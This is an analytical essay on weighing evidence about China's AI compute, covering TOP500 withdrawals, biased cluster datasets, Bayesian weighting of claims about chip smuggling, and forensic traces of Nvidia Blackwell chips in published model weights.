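A public record becomes less complete when owners stop contributing to it, as has happened with supercomputers. The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Operators enter by running a standard test that solves linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In 2022, China had 173 systems on the list and the United States had 126, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. By June 2026, China had 30 and the United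 States had 162, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

Older systems drop off the list as faster ones enter, and Chinese operators had mostly stopped submitting replacements. They had not lost most of their computing power in those four years. Accounts date the withdrawal from 2017 to as late as 2023, perhaps because operators held back their best machines first and the rest later.

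The main stated reason for China's halt in submissions to the TOP500 list of supercomputers is fear of US sanctions. A Chinese scientist involved in the work told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions. By then, Washington had blacklisted at least 12 Chinese organisations associated with supercomputing. The Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, also warned that companies that did well on the list might be blacklisted. The scientist spoke anonymously, and China's science ministry didn't answer the Post's questions. But Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*.

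The fear of sanctions was well founded. Pilz and colleagues note that announcements of Chinese supercomputers frequently led to US sanctions in the late 2010s and early 2020s. The US added the supercomputer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national computing centres to its Entity List.

Chinese scientists still wanted credit for their research, so they described work done on two unlisted machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. Dongarra visited Beijing in 2023 and told Ling, in *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, that China might already have three exascale machines (capable of at least one exaflop) running, more than any other country. China's own list of its top 100 supercomputers also omits these machines, according to insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing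 List* (2025). Anyone relying on the rankings would have thought that China had no exascale machines.

China regained first place in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that reached 2.198 exaflops on the standard test. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) quotes the industry analyst Addison Snell, who was more surprised by China's decision to submit the machine than by its speed. Tom's Hardware suggests that LineShine was safer to disclose because it uses only Chinese-designed parts, so Washington has no foreign supplier to cut off. This fits Green and Long's argument that states reveal the strengths their rivals can't easily counter.

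Even the disclosure of LineShine was selective. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives detailed performance figures but says the processor's exact model, manufacturer and production process are "not stated". The November 2026 TOP500 list included no other large system from China (TOP500, 2026).

LineShine is also a poor guide to China's AI compute. It contains no advanced AI chips, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) ranks it fourth on a lower-precision test that is closer to AI work. Dongarra puts its theoretical 8-bit speed at about 40 quintillion operations a second, equivalent to about 20,000 H100s. That is close to Liang's reported figure for DeepSeek and less than 1% of the official national total.

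### What a public dataset can find in China

Pilz and colleagues built their dataset partly because the TOP500 misses many AI systems. They ran automated searches for announcements of large clusters, and two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong. They estimate that the dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. China accounts for about 15% of the computing power in the dataset and the United States for about 75%.

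The researchers withheld their method for finding Chinese systems and left out details that would identify them. They say they wanted to protect their sources, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had later been censored or replaced with malware. They had little choice if publishing a source might lead to the same result. Other researchers can ask for the method, but ordinary readers can't check the Chinese entries as they can check the American ones.

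Many of the Chinese announcements that were found omitted the type or number of chips, or gave a speed without the arithmetic precision, which can make a system look twice as fast as it is. Some gave one total for several data centres, or counted server racks instead of chips. The table shows how much of some publicly estimated chip stocks could be found.

| Chips | Public estimate | Share found |
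|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, worldwide | 2.5 million to 4.5 million | 20% to 37% |
| H800 and A800 | More than 200,000 | Less than 1.5% |
| H20 | 1 million | 0% |
| Meta's H100s | 350,000 | 43% |
| ByteDance's Hopper chips | 310,000 | 3% |
| Tencent's Hopper chips | 230,000 | 0% |

One outside estimate excluded 30,000 H20 chips that DeepSeek probably owned, because it was unclear whether they were all in one place.

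Overall coverage of China looks much better. The Chinese systems that Pilz and colleagues found had between 10% and 20% of the total speed in a national estimate by the market research firm IDC in every year from 2020 to 2024. Both results can be right, because the dataset includes many Chinese systems whose owners announced a total speed but didn't name the chips.

The comparison depends on IDC's estimate, which may have some of the same gaps. IDC put China's total at 725 exaflops at the end of 2024, and the government's figure three months later was 748, so the two may draw on some of the same reports. If IDC missed all the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2024, the real total would be about 880 exaflops, and the dataset's coverage would fall from 20% to about 17%, a modest error for that year at least.

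Pilz and colleagues conclude that growing Chinese secrecy has had a limited effect on their coverage. They added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024. This is good evidence that they could still find systems, but weaker evidence that they found a representative mix, because coverage of the total could stay the same if state-funded centres replaced company clusters that were no longer visible.

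### Why the gaps are not random

Owners decide which Chinese clusters to announce, and their reasons depend on what the clusters contain, so the announced clusters are not a random sample. If a dataset covered a fifth of all Chinese clusters, an analyst could not rely on multiplying its total computing power by five to estimate the national total.

Suppose China has 100,000 H100e in clusters that their owners are willing to publicise and another 100,000 in clusters of restricted chips. A dataset captures 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, for a total of 22,000 H100e. An analyst who assumes 20% coverage of both groups would estimate the national total at 110,000 instead of 200,000, and the restricted share at 9% instead of 50%. Collecting more announcements would barely help, because the owners of restricted chips don't announce their clusters.

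Outside datasets usually over-represent projects that someone wants to show off, such as a machine built from Chinese parts or a computing centre that a local government paid for. Pilz and colleagues found that governments were much more open about their systems than companies were. The datasets are likely to miss restricted Nvidia chips, and perhaps also legally imported ones whose owners fear American or Chinese officials.

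The same bias affects data on how labs trained their models. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had used Chinese chips, but it could count only models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. About half of all models in the Epoch AI database that CNAS used have no recorded hardware, according to Pilz and colleagues. Labs' reasons for disclosing hardware changed as they came under more pressure to use Chinese chips and to hide restricted ones. A rising share of Chinese chips in such data could therefore mean that labs were using them more or just disclosing them more often.

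Labs don't reliably document their use of Chinese chips either. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its site in May 2026. Zhipu was the only notable lab that recorded using Huawei's Ascend chips in its training documents. It was already on the Entity List, so it may have had less to fear from disclosing it.

### When a lab looks too efficient

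Analysts often judge a lab's efficiency by dividing its model's capability by the compute used to train it. A lab that used three times as much compute as it stated therefore looks three times as efficient as it is.

Suppose an American lab used 6 units of compute to train a model, and a Chinese lab says it matched that model with 1 unit but really used 3. The Chinese lab seems six times as efficient as the American one but is only twice as efficient. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimates, the threefold error equals about nine and a half months of progress. An analyst might credit the lab's researchers with a breakthrough when the lab had used more compute than it reported.

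The error also carries over into forecasts. If the Chinese lab then obtains enough chips to use 12 units on its next model, the analyst expects the effects of a twelvefold increase, but the real increase is fourfold. The model would probably disappoint anyone who believed the original figure.

Outside estimates can be wrong even when no one has made a false statement. Cunningham suggests that a final training run takes a fifth of the compute that goes into developing a model. If so, comparing one lab's final run with another lab's whole development budget makes the first lab look five times as efficient as it is. For DeepSeek's V3, this confusion is a more likely source of error than DeepSeek lying about its compute by a factor of three.

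Overstating compute makes a lab seem less efficient. If it claims to have used 3 units but used only 1, it seems a third as efficient as it really is. The House committee's statement that DeepSeek was developed using more than 60,000 Nvidia chips could cause this error if someone took that number as the size of the cluster for V3. Their figure would be 29 times the 2,048 chips DeepSeek reported, and they might conclude that its engineers were unusually wasteful.

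### When a delivery looks too large

An understated stock also makes new chips seem more important than they are. If a country appears to have 1 unit of compute but secretly has 2, receiving another unit seems to increase its stock by 100%, when the real increase is 50%. Forecasts based on the understated stock will overestimate how much the new chips speed up AI progress.

For example, whether the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would transform Chinese AI depends partly on how many chips have been smuggled into China. In April 2026, Zakaria counted about 1.36 million H100e of legal imports and Chinese-made chips. Releasing the H200s would increase that stock by 44%. If the stock also includes his median estimate of smuggled chips, the increase is 33%. With the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips instead, it is 20%.

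The effect can be larger for a single lab. By Liang's conversion, Huawei's 16,000 Ascend chips would add about 10,000 H100e to DeepSeek's stock. That would be a 50% increase if DeepSeek has 20,000 H100e, as he reportedly said, but 25% if it has 40,000.

Conversely, officials who believed an overstated chip stock would underestimate how much a sale of chips would help the buyer. If a country claims 2 units but has 1, a delivery of 1 more seems to raise its stock by 50% but actually doubles it.

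Underestimating a lab's compute also makes restrictions look more effective than they are. If a lab seems to have 1 unit of compute but really has 2, losing half a unit of rented capacity appears to halve its compute but only reduces it by a quarter. Officials who underestimate the lab's stock will expect too much from the restriction, and may be surprised when the lab releases its next model on time.

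If outsiders see exactly half of the chip stock every year, they will underestimate its size but still calculate its growth rate correctly. Their growth estimates become wrong when the hidden share changes, or when they learn about old chips and count them as new ones.

In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman wrote for Epoch AI that smugglers had probably brought "tens of thousands" of powerful Nvidia chips into China. Nine months later, Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for 2024 alone and 280,000 for 2025. Anyone who took the earlier phrase to mean 50,000 chips in 2024 and compared that with the new 2025 figure would conclude that smuggling had grown more than fivefold in a year, whereas Epoch AI's estimates for the two years imply growth of 66%. Most of the apparent increase would come from chips that were already in China when Blablová and Rahman wrote.

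## How much weight should a statement about compute get?

A statement about Chinese compute deserves weight if the speaker would have been much less likely to make it had it been false. Five questions help an analyst judge that:

- Who was meant to hear it?
- What would a lie cost the speaker?
- Does the statement help or harm the speaker?
- How exact is it?
- Can anyone check it against a physical trace, such as a serial number or the published model?

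### A rack in Shanghai

Loan documents filed with Chinese regulators in November 2026 do well on nearly all of these. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan from a Shanghai bank and offered an Nvidia GB300 rack as collateral, giving its serial number. Bloomberg reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* in The Straits Times. They found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the product and that its model name matched a GB300 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips.

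Shuoyao's filing is much better evidence than an anonymous claim that China has Blackwell chips. The company was addressing a lender rather than Washington, and a borrower that invents collateral risks serious trouble with its bank. The filing also exposed Shuoyao to American investigators. However, the company had a reason to make its collateral look valuable, and the database can't confirm that the rack is in Shanghai.

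The filings also document very little compute. One rack equals about 180 H100e, while local media describe the site as designed for up to 800,000 servers. The filings cover only hardware that companies pledged for loans, so they don't show how much other hardware is there.

Another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, which makes the servers harder to trace. In May 2025 it had received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia, described to customs as "storage chassis". The product code was for computing servers, and the price of $264,108 per unit was far too high for a chassis but normal for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips. An analyst can reasonably trust the code and the price more than the description.

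People often speak more frankly when they don't expect outsiders to hear. In US court records quoted by Fortune (2026), an alleged smuggler reassured a partner, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence against us." But people also boast to their partners, so a private remark isn't necessarily true.

Companies write job adverts for recruits, who will soon find out what hardware they have to work with. Epoch AI (2026) studied 1,604 postings by Chinese AI companies and treats mentions of other chip lines as strong evidence that ByteDance is exploring alternatives to Nvidia. Z.ai boasts in one advert that it trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips. Epoch AI points out that such adverts don't show how many chips a company has.

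### Turning the answers into odds

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. The percentages in these examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often labs complain or confess.

If 95 of 100 labs that are short of chips claim scarcity, and 70 of 100 well-supplied labs do too, then 95 of the 165 claims are true. An analyst who started with even odds that a lab was short should therefore raise the probability only to 58% after it claims scarcity. The claim is weak evidence because most well-supplied labs would make it too.

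Suppose 1,000 labs buy restricted chips and 1,000 don't. If 10% of the buyers admit it, there are 100 true admissions. If 1% of the others say the same thing, perhaps to impress an investor, there are 10 false ones. So 100 of the 110 admissions are true, and hearing one raises the probability that a lab buys restricted chips from 50% to about 91%. An admission is strong evidence even though 90% of buyers never make one, because buyers are ten times as likely as the others to do so.

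The general rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false).

The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one lab in ten buys restricted chips, the odds before the admission are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by ten gives 10 to 9, a probability of 53% instead of 91%.

Some statements deserve no weight because the speaker would make them whether or not they were true. After Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged smuggling in December 2026, China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the "specific details", according to Hindustan Times' *China says ‘not aware of specifics’ after Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips*. The ministry had given Reuters nearly the same answer in February about DeepSeek's alleged Blackwell chips. Silence is almost as uninformative when most labs disclose nothing. If 95% of labs with restricted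 chips and 90% of labs without them are silent, a lab's silence raises the probability that it has restricted chips from 50% to only 51%.

An analyst who doubts these percentages can vary them. If between 50% and 90% of well-supplied labs complain of scarcity, the 58% figure ranges from 66% down to 51%, so the complaint is still weak evidence. The figure for the admission is more sensitive. If 5% of innocent labs make the same claim as a boast, rather than 1%, the figure falls from 91% to 67%.

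### When the document is in doubt

The 91% also assumes that the lab really made the admission. Suppose the evidence is a leaked document that an analyst thinks is 80% likely to be genuine, and that a forgery would be no evidence either way. The probability is then

(80% × 91%) + (20% × 50%) ≈ 83%.

If the document is as likely to be forged as genuine, the result is about 70%.

Even a few forgeries can make rare admissions much weaker evidence. Suppose 10% of labs that buy restricted chips admit it, and 1% of other labs falsely say they buy them. Finding an admission would then raise the probability that a lab buys restricted chips from 50% to 91%. If forgers attribute admissions to another 5% of labs in each group, apparent admissions come from 15% of buyers and 6% of the others, and finding one raises the probability from 50% to only 71%.

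The transcript of Liang Wenfeng's leaked remark that DeepSeek can buy "noncompliant" cards could be forged, or the transcription software could have gotten that word wrong. An analyst who is 90% sure the transcript is real and, separately, 90% sure the word is right should be 81% sure that Liang said it, which lowers the 91% estimate to 83%. Liang was also reassuring investors about supply, and a founder without restricted chips might have been tempted to say the same thing. Also applying the 5% rate for false boasts lowers the estimate to below 65%.

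### What Nvidia wants, and what it has said

The people who contradict Chinese accounts also have interests. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, which supplied about 9% of its revenue in fiscal 2026, down from 13% a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). "We should offer the most competitive chips we can to the Chinese market," Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said while lobbying in Washington in December 2025 (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). He added that he supported export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first. Nvidia therefore has a reason to argue that the controls aren't slowing China down and to play down smuggling.

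CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* lists Huang's earlier denials. In November 2025 he said Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion." Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months earlier. On 29 October 2026 he said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. A company in Nvidia's position would probably issue such denials whether smuggling was rare or common, so they should change an estimate of how much smuggling occurs very little.

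The exact wording of a denial matters too. In December 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson said the company hadn't "seen any substantiation or received tips" of fake data centres built to deceive it, then dismantled and smuggled into China. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Denies Claims Of DeepSeek Using Banned Blackwell AI Chips* reported this as a denial that DeepSeek used Blackwells at all. But Nvidia had said only that it knew of no evidence for one method of smuggling. DeepSeek could still have used Blackwells in other ways, such as by renting them abroad.

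Huang changed his position in the first week of December 2026. Early accounts of a closed House session on 1 December conflicted. The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) cited several lawmakers as saying he had admitted that Nvidia chips were smuggled. But one of them, Gregory Meeks, said Huang had acknowledged that American chips were diverted without specifically saying they were Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Huang settled the matter two days later at a public Senate hearing, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026).

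Jensen Huang's admission that Nvidia chips were smuggled deserves far more weight than the denials because it hurt Nvidia. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Congress was considering two bills to tighten chip controls, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. But the admission added little to what analysts already knew from a guilty plea and several prosecutions. Huang gave no quantity, so it doesn't help narrow Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips were smuggled. He also said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed.

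### American labs, officials and research firms

American AI labs compete with Chinese ones, and some favour tighter controls. Fortune reports that Anthropic has argued that strong controls are crucial to keeping the American lead and has described smugglers' creative methods. Nvidia called some of Anthropic's anecdotes "tall tales". Huang's testimony shows that Anthropic was right about smuggling in general, though Nvidia could still be right about those anecdotes. An American lab also benefits from doubts about a Chinese rival's hardware, because a cheap model looks less impressive if its maker secretly had more chips. Amodei's acceptance of DeepSeek's $6 million figure therefore carries some weight.

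Congressional committees want stricter enforcement. John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China called enforcement of the H200 rule essential "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Politicians with these aims benefit from large smuggling estimates, but they can also compel testimony and documents, which deserve more weight than the politicians' descriptions of them.

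Unnamed officials risk less by being wrong, because the public can't hold them to account. The unnamed official who told Reuters about DeepSeek's Blackwells stated the policy behind the claim: "We're not shipping Blackwells to China." Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, said US intelligence indicated that Moonshot had relied on Anthropic's Fable model, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*. His claim is somewhat more credible because he gave his name, but the government hasn't published the intelligence.

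Research firms that sell estimates have mixed incentives, because striking numbers attract clients but a record of mistakes should drive them away. Culper Research has a more direct interest. It is a short-seller, so it profits if a company's share price falls. It alleged that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's "compute revenues" in fiscal 2026, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, repeated the claim in a letter. That is more than double the 9% share of revenue attributed to China. Culper might still be right, because it included smuggled chips and sales through intermediaries in South-East Asia, which Nvidia's accounts wouldn't assign to China.

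### An interested official who was partly right

A speaker with an interest in a claim is more likely to assert it when it is false, but the claim may still be true. The official who accused DeepSeek of training V4 on Blackwells had such an interest. But in November 2026, Will DePue reported traces of Blackwells in the published weights (the adjustable numbers) of six Chinese models, including both versions of V4.

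Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking starting values, dividing the job among many workers on the chip. The number of workers depends on the chip's processing units. Hopper chips have 132 processing units and Blackwells have 148 or 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 workers share the job, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If 40 share it, the same worker fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The original pattern can survive training because some weights, such as those for symbols the model never encounters, hardly change.

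DePue ran the software on a physical Blackwell B300 and exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected from V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4. An older H100 reproduced the surviving starting values in DeepSeek's V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

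V4 contained signs of American hardware, although outsiders took more than six months to find them. These signs support the official's claim that DeepSeek used Blackwells, but not the prediction that it would remove the evidence. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, DePue's report cautions that the traces do not establish whether anyone violated export controls or where the chips were, so they cannot settle whether the chips were in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek could also have created the starting values on Blackwells and then trained the model on other chips.

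The result for V3 fits DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s. But H100s and H200s leave the same pattern, so the result can't rule out the use of restricted chips.

DePue wrote on social media that he had "conclusive forensic evidence" that four Chinese labs had built their newest models on Blackwells, Blaze Media reports. He was more careful in his report, where he wrote that the pattern "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". The report deserves more trust because it is more exact and its readers can test it. DePue also says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. They are unnamed and work for competitors of the Chinese labs, but he published his code, so other researchers can check the results themselves.

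The table grades six statements by the same questions.

| Statement | Audience | Cost of a lie | Effect on speaker | Exactness | Physical check | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuoyao's loan filing | Bank, regulators | Trouble with the bank | Helps get the loan, invites US scrutiny | Serial number | Warranty database | High, for one rack |
| DeepSeek's V3 figures | Public | Damaged reputation | Flattering | Chips and hours | Model size, Hopper pattern | Fairly high, for one run |
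| Liang's "noncompliant" remark | Investors | Lost trust | Reassuring, harmful once leaked | No quantity | None | Moderate |
| Huang's 2025 denials | Public | Some trust in Washington | Helpful | Sweeping | Nvidia's own site checks | Low |
| Huang's 2026 admission | Senate | Possible prosecution | Harmful | No quantity | Seized and traced servers | High that smuggling happens, none on its scale |
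| Official's Blackwell claim | Reporters | Low, if anonymous | Supports stricter controls | Chip and place | V4's weights | Low at first, higher since November |

### Why ten reports can count as one

Newspapers in India and Singapore carried the Reuters story about DeepSeek's Blackwells, and The Decoder summarised it, but the three reports together cite only one official.

Counting such repeats separately can make weak evidence look strong. In the earlier example, a complaint of scarcity multiplies the odds by 95/70, or about 1.36. Ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength would multiply the odds by about 21, raising a 50% probability to about 95%. If nine of the ten repeat the first, the probability should rise only to 58%.

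Copied claims are easiest to spot when they share an unusual detail. In July 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* stated without a source that DeepSeek had trained R1 on 50,000 Hopper chips. It gave the same breakdown by type as SemiAnalysis's estimate of all the chips DeepSeek could use, so it was almost certainly repeating that estimate, directly or indirectly, but it presented the total as the size of one training cluster.

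A claim gains no new evidence when a famous or official source repeats it. Warren's letter brought Culper's figure to a wider audience without adding support for it. DePue's analysis counts separately from the official's claim about V4 because he worked from files that anyone can download and didn't rely on the official.

Many reports are only partly independent of each other. Three anonymous sources may have separate jobs but have read the same intelligence summary. If an analyst can't tell whether they have, it is safer to count them as slightly more than one source than as three.

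### Can't an analyst invent a motive for anything?

A sceptic could object that an analyst can use motives to dismiss any statement. When Huawei's founder says his chips are a generation behind, an analyst can accuse him of hiding his strength, and when he says that worries about chips are unnecessary, the same analyst can call it propaganda. Nothing Huawei says will change the mind of someone who reasons like this.

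The official's prediction about V4 had the same weakness. If DeepSeek was going to remove the signs of American chips, then either finding signs or finding none could seem to confirm the accusation. But under Bayes' rule, if finding signs makes the accusation more likely, finding none must make it less likely. For example, if traces survive in 60% of models made on Blackwells and a test wrongly finds them in 1% of other models, finding a trace would raise a 50% probability to 98%, and finding none would lower it to 29%.

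The best protection against interpreting a statement to fit a conclusion is to write down predictions before hearing it. Before a company's next earnings call, an analyst can estimate the percentage chance that its executives will complain of a chip shortage if the company has one, and the chance that they will if it doesn't. If they do complain, the analyst can't then decide that only a company in real need would have said so. The percentages will still be guesses, but other people can see and dispute them.

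DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips, which would give analysts a chance to try this method. If the company later says that it did so, an analyst who has committed to a prediction in advance could check whether V5's starting values match those an Nvidia chip would generate. A match would count against the claim, though not decisively, because DeepSeek could have created the values on Nvidia chips before moving the work to Huawei's. Finding no match would be weaker evidence in DeepSeek's favour, because DePue has published his method and any lab can now change how it creates those values.
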